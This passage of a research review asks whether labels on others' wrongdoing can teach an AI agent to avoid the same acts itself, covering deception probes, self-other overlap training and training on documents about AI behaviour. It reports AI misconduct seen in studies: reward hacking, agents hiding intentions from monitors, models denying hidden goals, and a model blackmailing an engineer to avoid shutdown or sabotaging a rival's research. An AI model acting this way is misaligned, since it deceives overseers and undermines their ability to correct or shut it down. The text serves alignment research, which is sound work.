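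A description such as "takes the money" fits Alice, Bob or the agent equally well. The designers supply the subject and write the code that applies the verdict to the action the agent is about to choose, so they build in the transfer by hand. In terms of the toy example, the classifier uses something like the shared feature *D*, and its verdict does not depend on whether the agent represents itself and Alice similarly.

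This arrangement even produces a rule that covers only the agent's own conduct. The program scores only the commands available to the agent, so the agent avoids stealing but has no reason to stop anyone else from stealing. A text game makes this easy because it lists the agent's actions separately from what other people do. The drawback is that the program ignores consequences, so "I open the gate" seems harmless even if there is a tiger behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that penalties added to the reward have an advantage here because they are applied after the consequences are visible.

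For deception, the harder requirement is that the description include whatever makes the act wrong. "I report that the test passed" can describe an honest report or a lie, depending on what the agent believes about the test. A game's list of commands doesn't include that belief. The agent could describe its own actions more fully, but then it might learn to make them sound harmless, much as the agents in OpenAI's monitoring experiment learned to hide their intentions while they kept hacking.

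The penalty in the Jiminy Cricket formula is also separate from Q, the agent's own estimate of what is worth doing. The agent behaves better because another program overrides its choices, and without that program nothing in the formula would keep the agent from stealing.

### Viewpoint and authorship

In robotics, "third-person" usually refers to the position of the camera. *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) trained simulated agents to copy a demonstrator seen from a different angle. These agents did nearly as well as agents that learned from first-person demonstrations, which is an easier problem. A policy trained on first-person data failed badly when applied unchanged to the third-person setting. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Klein and Singla, 2023) let the learner choose which perspective to watch from. A survey, *Learning from Observation*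 (2025), divides the later methods into those that translate the demonstrator's view into the learner's and those that learn features shared across views.

These methods deal with how an action looks. The learner then copies the action because its training rewards it for matching the demonstrator, so it would copy Alice's lie as readily as her handshake.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos filmed from the actor's viewpoint with wearable cameras. The questions cover seven kinds of norm, including safety, privacy and politeness, and the best model tested scored 54%. The camera is roughly where a robot's would be, but the person acting is still someone else. The test also measures only answers, so a model could get every question right and still behave rudely itself.

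Viewpoint and authorship can therefore vary independently:

| | Somebody else acts | The agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Seen from outside | A film of Alice deceiving Bob | A ceiling camera's recording of the robot |
| Seen from the actor's position | EgoNormia's videos | What the robot sees as it works |

Imitation methods help an agent move between the rows. The first-person problem is moving from the left column to the right. The berry-field images in which the learner gets zapped belong in the top right cell.

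### Robots and injury reports

Robot designers can't let robots injure people to collect labelled examples, so they need labels from elsewhere. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, started with American hospital reports of 338,265 injuries from 2023. A language model turned these reports into short first-person scenes, narrated by the injured person or sometimes by a bystander such as a parent. In one scene, a 51-year-old man is slicing carrots on a mandoline and the instruction is to forget the guard. Two leading models at the time agreed with about 90% of human judgements of such instructions.

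In most of these scenes, the "I" is the victim. A robot that took them literally would learn to protect itself from injury. For it to learn a rule against injuring others, someone has to recast the robot as the person who causes the injury.

Sermanet and colleagues also generated "constitutions", lists of rules for a model's prompt, from edited pictures of homes and offices rather than from the injury reports. One rule reads "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A model checks each instruction against the list and can reject it before the robot acts. One short constitution raised agreement on the injury scenes from 89.7% to 94.7%. In another test, they told the model to treat good as bad but still follow any constitution it had. Agreement across the whole benchmark was then 33.6% without a constitution and 80.9% with the best one. Written rules can therefore guide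 a model with unreliable judgement, as long as it still follows them.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that models recognise dangers better than they judge actions. The leading models of September 2025 averaged 92.3% at naming the injury that could occur in a written scene, but the best scored only 74% at judging whether a proposed action would make things better or worse. The models did even worse on rules about the robot's own body, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". When asked to point at the objects in a picture that they could safely handle, they broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Labelled examples of other people lifting things would not have helped much, because whether a crate is safe to lift depends on who is lifting it.

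Jindal and colleagues then fine-tuned a robotics model on 200 pictures with rules, using reinforcement learning to penalise it for pointing at a forbidden object. The fine-tuned model broke fewer rules than any of the major models. The penalties are first-person labels, since they apply to the model's own choices, but they are safe to collect because the model only has to point.

Another approach is to make the judge and the robot separate systems. In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 438 videos of household robots doing dangerous things and tested whether models could raise the alarm in time. They also built a guard in which a small, fast model watches continuously and consults a larger one when it is unsure. Either model can trigger an intervention. The guard only judges the robot, so it doesn't need to apply the labels to itself. But the guard doesn't change the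 robot's preferences, and a robot that keeps learning under such a guard may learn to do whatever the guard misses.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) transfer labels most directly, in *ROBOSHACKLES*. They edited a hazard, such as a knife beside a person's hand, into opening frames from real recordings of robot arms, then generated video of the arm causing harm. For training, they combined 6,000 of these clips with 6,000 ordinary, safe ones. In each hazardous clip, they replaced the arm's action with "do nothing" and trained a robot-control model to give that response to the scene and the command. The harmful outcome played a smaller role, in a second training term that pushed the model's internal summary of the scene away from the outcome's features until the similarity between the two was no more than 0.2.

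The model produced some movement in 98.92% of hazardous test scenes before this training and in 9.67% afterwards. Yin and colleagues in effect put the agent in the wrongdoer's place and rewrote the action, a step that training on Alice's deceptions leaves out. They also obtained labels for serious injuries without anyone getting hurt, which would not be possible with reinforcement on a real robot.

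However, the 9.67% counts only hazardous scenes, and a robot that never moved would score zero. The safe clips are included to keep the model from learning to do nothing in every scene. Doing nothing can also be the wrong response, for example when a robot could move the knife away from a child. The designers can apply the method only where they can recognise the hazard from the opening scene and the command, which would seldom be enough to show that an agent was about to lie.

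## Finding and changing how a model represents itself

In most of these systems, designers connected the labels to the agent's choices from outside the agent. Byrnes's interpretability idea would make the connection inside it, by finding the structure that represents "X deceives Y", substituting the agent for X and giving the result a bad score.

In the toy example with only *O* (deception by another) and *M* (deception by the agent), this means moving the weight of −1 that training put on *O* to *M*. The agent's own deception would then score −1 and Alice's would score 0, which is the own-conduct rule that training on the labels alone could not produce.

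A real model doesn't come with such a list of features. Programmers would need to find a representation of deception that keeps the deceiver separate from the rest, but the model might store "Alice lied to Bob" as a single pattern, with no separate part for Alice that they could replace with the agent. They would also need to find what represents the agent when it is about to act. A feature that responds only to descriptions of the agent would not help, just as the war records did not help the soldier who had lost his memory. The edit would then have to last as the agent continued to learn.

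*When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) offers a lead on locating a model's self-concept. It identifies a direction in the internal activity of the language model Llama 70B that affects how the model processes questions about itself. A direction is a pattern across many units, which researchers can strengthen or weaken by adding or subtracting it. But writing about oneself is different from being about to act, so this direction may not be what belongs in Alice's place.

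### Self-other overlap

It may be possible to change how a model represents itself without first mapping its concepts. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained models to increase self-other overlap, the similarity between a model's internal activity when it processes matters about itself and when it processes the same matters about others. The idea comes from neuroscience. Extreme altruists show more self-other overlap in a brain region involved in empathy, and people with psychopathic traits show less in response to pain.

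The main test puts the model in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap item and another contains an expensive one, and only the model knows which is which. Both want to steal the expensive item. Bob asks where it is, and the model has to recommend a room. Sending Bob to the cheap item counts as deception.

The training works as follows:

1. Write two prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model wants to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob.
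2. Run the model on both prompts and record its activity at one chosen layer. This gives two lists of *n* numbers, *a* for the self prompt and *b* for the Bob prompt.
3. Calculate the loss, which is the average squared difference between the lists: L = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)².
4. Use gradient descent on a small set of added weights to reduce L, then repeat with other items and wordings.

No step labels deception as bad or rewards an honest answer. The reasoning is that the model would not mislead itself about where the item is, so it should not mislead Bob either if it processes his request more like its own.

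Carauleanu and colleagues trained each of three models five times and tested every version on 250 scenarios with new rooms and objects. They measured general ability with MT-Bench, a set of questions scored out of ten.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | When told to be honest | After training | MT-Bench before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26, 7.30 |
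| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81, 8.40 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96, 8.50 |

The effect also extended to other versions of the story. Across seven rewordings that changed Bob's name, the talk of stealing, or the question, average deception fell from 57% to 12% in Mistral, from 98% to 10% in Gemma, and from 100% to 1% in CalmeRys. In a new scenario about a treasure hunt, deception fell to zero in the two larger models but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral.

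These effects are large, but the honest answer in all of these scenarios is the room with the valuable object. A model that had only learned to name that room, whoever was asking, would score just as well. Mistral's explanations give some reason to suspect this. In one example after training, it correctly directed Bob to an espresso machine, but added that the plastic fork in the other room was "a decoy to mislead others". A scenario in which Bob is looking for the cheap object would help to show whether the model had learned to answer honestly or only to name the room with the valuable object.

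Overlap and honesty are also loosely linked in Gemma. Its deception fell by about 90 percentage points, but one measure of the difference between its self and other activity, averaged over its MLP layers, stayed at 0.527. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured the attention layers instead, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.67.

They also tried the method on small reinforcement learning agents. A blue agent is told which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent, which isn't told, follows it. They first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the wrong landmark. They then kept this reward but added a loss that made the blue agent's internal activity similar whether or not the red agent was in view. The blue agent came to behave much like one that had never been rewarded for deception.

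In this experiment, greater overlap means that the red agent's presence makes less difference to the blue one. An agent that ignores its follower can't lure it, but it also can't wait for it or warn it. This may also explain why average overlap could be used to distinguish deceptive agents from honest ones, with 94% accuracy over a few hundred episodes and 100% over more. The deceptive agent had to respond to its follower, while the honest one could head for the goal regardless. An agent that guided its follower around a hazard would presumably have low overlap too.

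### Whether overlap carries a norm across

Most useful work requires an agent to distinguish itself from others. If a user wants coffee, the agent should bring the user a cup and not want one itself. Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether models still made this distinction after training. In their test story, the model and Bob find the same kind of object in different rooms, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. Mistral and Gemma still answered perfectly, and CalmeRys fell from 100% to 95.2%, so the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. However, the training used only three pairs of prompt templates, and training broad enough to cover most kinds of deception might do more damage. The researchers expect future versions for language models to include a loss term that protects ability.

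Later learning might also undo the overlap. An agent that is rewarded when it charges its own battery, but not when another robot charges, has an incentive to tell the two events apart again. The experiment with the blue agent applied the overlap loss throughout the extra training, so it doesn't show what would happen if the loss were removed while deception was still rewarded.

The choice of "other" matters more for the first-person problem. The training pairs match the model with Bob, the person it might deceive, but transferring a label from Alice to the agent would require matching the agent with Alice, the deceiver. Overlap with Bob might make an agent treat his interests more like its own, but it gives the agent no information about what a programmer has marked as wrong in Alice's conduct.

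Suppose a designer did write pairs that match the agent with Alice, such as "you are deceiving Bob" and "Alice is deceiving Bob". The loss falls as the two representations get closer, wherever they meet. Suppose also that the toy assessor gives −1 to Alice's deception and +0.5 to the agent's own because lying has sometimes benefited it. If the representations meet halfway, both score −0.25. The agent's deception now scores slightly negative, but Alice's scores much less negative than before. If the agent's representation moves all the way to Alice's, both score −1, which is the impersonal rule.

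Independent replications of the method are hard to find. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, accept that overlap can produce behaviour that looks aligned, but call the method "primarily intuition-driven" and point out that it depends on correctly identifying the self and other representations. This matters for the burglar prompts, which differ in whether they mention "you" or "Bob". The difference in activity that training reduces may therefore partly reflect the difference between a pronoun and a name.

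Kuhn and colleagues' alternative starts from an agent that has learned to act in one environment, and uses its way of acting as a guide to what other agents look like. In a small grid world, the system watched an agent heading for an edge while a decoy moved about at random. Despite the decoy, the system learned to imitate the agent and performed almost as well. So far, it only works out what another agent is doing. Kuhn and colleagues leave the hard part of the first-person problem, combining the other agent's aims with the system's own, to future work.

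### What a linear probe learns

Probes provide evidence about the other part of Byrnes's idea, finding the concept of deception. A linear probe takes the model's internal activity at some point in a text, as a list of numbers *h*, and calculates a score *w* · *h* + *b*. Researchers record *h* for examples labelled honest or deceptive, then choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate the two groups, without changing the model. The model's choices don't depend on the probe's score, but the probe otherwise closely resembles the linear thought assessor in the toy example, so how well probes generalise is a clue to how well an assessor would.

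Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built some of the best-known deception probes in 2025. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. One was trained on true statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. Another was trained on short role-plays in which a character had a reason to deceive someone or to tell the truth. The third was trained by comparing the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you being deceptive?"

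Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards scores 0. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that probes trained on Goldowsky-Dill's contrasting instructions scored 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that their training had not covered. The tests included a scenario where a model conceals insider trading without being told to.

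These probes also respond to deceptive content when nobody is trying to deceive. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested them on sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, the mistaken beliefs of a medieval peasant, and deceptive lines that the model recited as an actor or translated. The probes often raised false alarms.

False alarms make a model harder to monitor, but they are partly encouraging for the first-person problem. They suggest that the model represents its own deception and deceptive words it is only repeating in overlapping ways, as with the shared feature *D*. However, an agent that avoided everything with a high score on such a probe would refuse harmless tasks, such as translating a spy novel.

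A high score on one test can also be misleading about what a probe has learned. Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer factual questions as themselves and as characters such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. Goldowsky-Dill's instruction-trained probe separated true answers from false ones fairly well in Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 0.862. But every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true one followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could separate them by the prompt alone. When the researchers put both true and false answers after the character's prompt, the score fell to 0.438, which is worse than guessing. The role-play probe's score fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819.

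Part of the explanation is that probes can respond to whether an answer follows instructions rather than whether it is true. In another test, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, against "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. The instruction-trained probe scored 0.170 on these questions and the role-play probe 0.393, so both tended to score the wrong answer higher. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included cases where the instructions demanded a false answer. It scored 0.976 on the characters and 1.000 on the brackets, although they had designed its training to remove this confusion.

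Jayabahu shows that training labels may not determine what a probe learns. In one experiment, reinforcement taught Gemma 2 9B to reveal a secret number, 0 or 1, to an ally and to give a rival the opposite. A probe trained to read the number only from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 with rivals, so it ranked almost every case backwards. With an ally, the true number is always the answer the game calls for, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. It also had about twice as many examples, but the model had clearly kept the true number in a form that a probe could read. This remedy required labelled conversations with rivals, which a designer would hope to cover by generalising from safer situations.

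### From instructed lies to uninstructed ones

A lie that a model tells on command is in one sense its own, since the model produces it. This leaves open whether a probe trained on such lies also detects lies the model tells without being told to.

Probes vary widely in how well they transfer between kinds of deception. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios that either told it to deceive or merely gave it a reason to. A probe trained on the instructed lies reached an AUROC of 0.918 on the spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. A probe trained on spontaneous lies reached 0.999 on instructed ones. The directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction and chance would give 0.011. But when the task also included classifying the type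 of deception, the probe trained on instructed examples correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports less encouraging results, with detectors scoring 0.90 to 1.00 on lies that followed an instruction but only 0.53 to 0.72 on other lies. Instructed lies made up over 90% of the deceptive responses in its test data, so a good overall score would have hidden the failure on other lies.

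Fine-tuning a model to detect its own lies has a similar limit. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models from the Gemma 3 family on half of their categories of lie. The AUROC on those categories rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on the other half it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75. Training on false claims of inability in one task helped the models detect similar lies told when deliberately failing at chess, but training on factual lies did not help them detect lies in role-play. Labelling errors may explain some of the failure, since a stronger model changed about a quarter of the labels when it reviewed them.

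### Training on other models' lies

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using third-person labels. It trained probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts, nearly all from sources other than the model being probed. In a typical transcript, an assistant makes a true or false statement, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant says yes or no. The label records whether this reply is false, which anyone can check from the conversation.

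They then tested eight versions of a model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One, for example, made up citations when asked about AI safety. The same denial could be a lie from one version and true from another, so the text alone was not enough to identify the lies. The probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. An earlier study by Alan Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on this kind of test. The more varied training data probably helped, although simply comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny the lie worked about as well as the probes.

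This is good evidence that labels on others' lies can help to recognise a model's own. But the transcripts put the other models' words in the assistant's turn, where the probed model's own words would normally be, and the user addresses the assistant as "you". This format puts the model in the liar's place, much as Yin and colleagues put their robot in the wrongdoer's place. A video of Alice doesn't put the learner in her place. A harder test would be to rewrite the same falsehoods as stories about other people, train a probe on those stories, and apply it to the hidden goals.

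A programmer may also have to decide which of a model's selves to look for. One of the eight versions promoted a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe detected its false denials to enterprise customers almost perfectly, scoring 0.997, but with free users it scored 0.75 and flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may, in a sense, believe that it has no hidden goal. If a model has several such personas, a programmer who attached a bad score to "I am deceiving Bob" in one of them might leave the others unchanged.

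### From detecting to changing

A thought assessor also has to work before the agent acts. Luikham found that probes could detect spontaneous deception while the model was writing its answer, but hardly at all at the end of the prompt, just before the answer began. At that point, even a probe trained on spontaneous lies was right only 53% of the time, little better than guessing. An assessor might have more evidence to use if the model wrote out its reasoning first.

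Yet directions from that same point changed the model's behaviour most effectively. When Luikham subtracted a direction derived from instructed omissions, the average score for spontaneous omission fell from 49.7 to 17.4 out of 100, and adding the direction raised it to 75.5. Subtracting the corresponding direction for fabrication turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, although random directions of the same strength did so 35% of the time. Directions derived from instructed lies therefore also affect spontaneous ones, but the researcher has to apply the change from outside at every word. An agent with the own-conduct rule would have to reject the lie without being steered.

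## How text about others changes what a language model does

A language model often behaves like the people described in its training text, even though nobody has rewritten those descriptions in the first person or edited the model's representation of itself. The agent Byrnes had in mind would not do this, because developers train the two systems differently.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model processes a huge collection of text. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the learning algorithm adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. To write, the model calculates these probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. If it has learned that shopkeepers in a certain kind of story usually admit to overcharging, it will usually write the admission when it continues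 such a story. A chatbot works in the same way, by continuing a transcript in which one speaker is an AI assistant.

A language model that observes the letter "a" in pretraining becomes more likely to output "a" in the same context. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). A person's brain predicts sights and sounds separately from sending commands to the arms and mouth. A pretrained model also imitates without the desire that leads people to imitate those they admire.

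Byrnes does not expect an agent trained by reinforcement learning to imitate in this way. If it sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns how to get ice cream, but it will join the queue only if it already wants some.

Byrnes attributes about 99% of a language model's competent behaviour to imitation, and illustrates this with guesses about a difficult proof. An untrained model might write the correct proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, reinforcement from human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement on tasks that a program can check to 30%. On these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total increase. These figures describe where an ability comes from, but a much smaller change in probability could still change which of its many available behaviours a model prefers, and that may matter more for honesty.

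### Copying the act or taking up the verdict

Text contains many third-person labels, such as a narrator's contempt for a liar. A model trained on such text might learn to copy the lying, or it might learn from the contempt to avoid lying.

Training a model only to predict text favours copying the behaviour the text describes, even when the text condemns it. Suppose a model has read 100 stories about someone who dents a borrowed car and could blame another driver. The character lies in 70 of them, and the narrator always condemns the lie. If the model predicts accurately, it will write the lie 70% of the time when it continues new stories like these, and it will say the lie was wrong if a user asks.

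The verdict can change what the model does if it helps the model infer which character it is writing. Suppose that 60 of the stories are about rogues, who all lie, and 40 are about people the narrator calls honest, 10 of whom lie. A model writing an honest person's part will lie in 25% of cases. The condemnation can therefore reduce lying only if the model treats the assistant's part as an honest person's.

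In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) directly tested copying, using insecure code. He fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on clean code mixed with one other kind of text, then asked it for programs it could write securely or insecurely.

| Text added to the training data | Answers with insecure code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Insecure code, presented as correct | 83.3% |
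| Insecure code, marked "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Prose about the dangers, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% |

The warnings made no statistically significant difference. The model trained on them also wrote the warning into every answer, so it had learned the condemnation as well as the code, as in the car stories. Telling it in the system prompt to be secure did not help.

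These percentages are consistent with samples of 30 answers. If the samples were that small, the rise from 16.7% to 33.3% after reading prose amounts to five answers and could be due to chance, but the gap between 16.7% and 76.7% is far too large for chance to explain. A 3-billion-parameter model is weak at reading comprehension by current standards, and a larger one might benefit more from a warning.

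In Enkhbayar's data, the forbidden code always came right after the warning, so a model that predicted the text well had to produce that code. A story in which a character considers a lie and decides against it also condemns lying, but the refusal comes next, so copying the pattern leads the model towards the behaviour the developer wants.

### Documents about AI systems

Text can also change a model's behaviour without giving it an example to copy. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, wrote two sets of fictional documents about Anthropic's model Claude. Both sets discuss reward hacking in general terms, but Claude never does it in one and often does it in the other. The researchers further trained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with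 known faults.

The largest model hacked in 4.7% of cases before this training, 9.1% after training on documents stating that Claude hacks, and 3.5% after training on documents stating that it doesn't. A Haiku model's rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the unfavourable documents and fell to 2.9% with the favourable ones. Two of the other models did not follow this pattern. The smallest did not hack less after the favourable documents, perhaps because it struggled to stay on task, and another did not hack more after the unfavourable ones.

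The favourable documents had a side effect in the largest model. Hacking fell, but the share of answers in which the model reasoned about how to get a high reward rose from 0.5% to 2.2%. Some of these documents claimed that doing what the user intends is the best way to maximise reward, and the model apparently learned the focus on reward along with the good behaviour.

Ordinary web text contains a lot about AI, including science fiction villains and researchers' warnings about deceptive systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such text by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 500 billion tokens each. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total,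 in which AIs facing a high-stakes choice behaved badly (for one version) or well (for the other). The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a series of choices between two actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own.

| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
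|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 31% suggests that existing writing about AI makes models behave worse. Models seem to copy the behaviour it describes, even though much of it condemns that behaviour. However, the filter removed both fiction about evil machines and researchers' warnings, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the worse behaviour.

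The documents about well-behaved AIs worked far better than removing the bad examples. They often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and then rejects it, whereas a model trained on almost no text about AI has had no examples of that dilemma. But the test only requires picking the better of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task. The questions are also only about what the AI itself would do, so they can't distinguish a rule about the AI's own conduct from one that applies to anyone.

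In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers at OpenAI repeated the experiment on a larger model with harder tests. They trained copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, the same number about badly behaved AIs, or neither. They did this during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

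On the two-option questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller. In realistic conversations, the two sets of documents had similar effects on most tests, and both models given documents did at least as well as the model given neither set. The model given documents about bad AIs did best on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests where they worked as agents, the models had about the same average scores.

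Documents about bad AIs did not make the model worse everywhere, as we would expect if it only copied the behaviour they described. OpenAI's tentative explanation is that either set of documents makes the model more likely to pick up on questions of good and bad AI conduct when they arise. Tice and colleagues found a hint of the same effect. After they trained all four models to be helpful and safe, the one given extra documents about bad AIs made fewer bad choices than the one given ordinary text. Perhaps later training can steer a model away from misconduct only if the model has already learned what misconduct looks like.

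### Whose conduct the text describes

The model also has to connect what it reads to the character it plays. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in staged dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a rival's research much less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a random name. They interpret this to mean that under another name the model partly drops the character Anthropic has trained and falls back on what it has read about AIs in general.

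They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have. Afterwards, the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" The agent that watches videos of an AI called Joe without believing that it is Joe has the same problem. The difference between the answers was still present in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product.

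Despite the gap, a large set of the documents, combined with fictional stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though neither the documents nor the stories concerned blackmail. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and described what the AI felt and why it acted as it did.

Training a model on text written in a human's role can also change how it behaves as an assistant. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models that learned to respond as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, in a way that implied a particular belief. In the usual assistant role, or with no role, they still favoured that belief in all 30 combinations of model and setting, at 44% to 88% of its original strength. However, these models had practised speaking as the person in the first person,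 which goes further than reading about one.

Another of Anthropic's datasets comes closest to testing third-person labels. Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI turning down temptations much like those in the tests, which reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Misconduct fell to about 3% when the AI in the transcripts also discussed its values and explained its refusal, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

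The researchers then trained the model on transcripts in which the user, rather than the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant advised them. This worked as well as the largest set of transcripts that tempted the AI itself, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the model behaved better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

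Here a model learned to judge other people's plans and then behaved better itself, which is what Byrnes wanted from the videos of Alice. But the assistant made the judgements in the training text, so the model learned to advise against wrongdoing instead of learning by watching. Enkhbayar's model also learned to give warnings in its own voice, but its training text then included the insecure code. A useful test would be to train a model on text in which a human friend gives the same advice to a character in a novel, and see how much of the improvement remains.

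Descriptions of good conduct seem to work less well without demonstrations. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages under a seven-clause charter. The midtraining documents covered all seven clauses, but the later fine-tuning examples called for only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed clerks applying the two clauses with documents that only described them doing so. A developer who wants a model to behave well in situations nobody can demonstrate would have to rely on descriptions alone.

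### What later training leaves in place

In text, people who act kindly are seldom hiding a plot, so a model that imitates them mostly stays kind when circumstances change. An agent trained by reinforcement alone would not have this kindness. Byrnes expects reinforcement on checkable tasks to dilute the kindness a model learned from text. *Foom & Doom 2* describes this as an exchange rate, at which developers give up some of that good behaviour for competence. Better training tasks might improve the rate, but Byrnes doesn't know whether they could prevent the loss entirely.

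The evidence so far suggests that how long the effects of text last depends largely on what later training rewards. When the text and the later training both encourage good conduct, the effects last fairly well. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on chosen conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about good AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents survived reinforcement aimed at harmlessness, and that behaviour kept improving. Such training can also undo the effects of bad text. In Hu and colleagues' study, it removed nearly all of the deception and test-tampering that the unfavourable documents had caused, and left only small differences in milder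 hacking.

The documents have less lasting effect when the later training is neutral. OpenAI's experiment used reinforcement learning that rewarded solving problems, and afterwards the models trained on good and bad documents differed little except on the two-option questions.

Baines and colleagues studied a neutral case in which a clerk hiring a crew could either follow a charter, which never mentions cost, or choose the cheapest crew. They gave models 8,192 training examples in which both motives led to the same choice. An overseer's labels are ambiguous in the same way when every lie is caught. In tests where the motives conflicted, a model given documents about charter-following clerks followed the charter 90% of the time, while one given documents about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

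The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour profit over the charter. The first model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, even though it had read 190 million tokens about the charter and still endorsed it in conversation. As with the overseer's 15 mistaken labels, only the few odd examples distinguish the two rules, so nothing in the rest of the data counteracts them.

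Reinforcement learning reduced the charter's effect even without conflicting examples. In a model that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents made a difference of 34% under supervised fine-tuning but 8% under reinforcement learning. A model that did reason first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. It may have lost some of the rules or just not applied them.

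Training that rewards misconduct is the hardest case. Models rewarded for hacking can become worse in unrelated ways, for example by helping malicious users or resisting oversight. A known remedy is to tell the model during this training that hacking is acceptable in the task, so that it doesn't see itself as a wrongdoer. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B the same message in advance, through about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. But after reinforcement taught it to hack, its misconduct score on a scale from 0 to 1 was between 0.37 and 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not read the documents.

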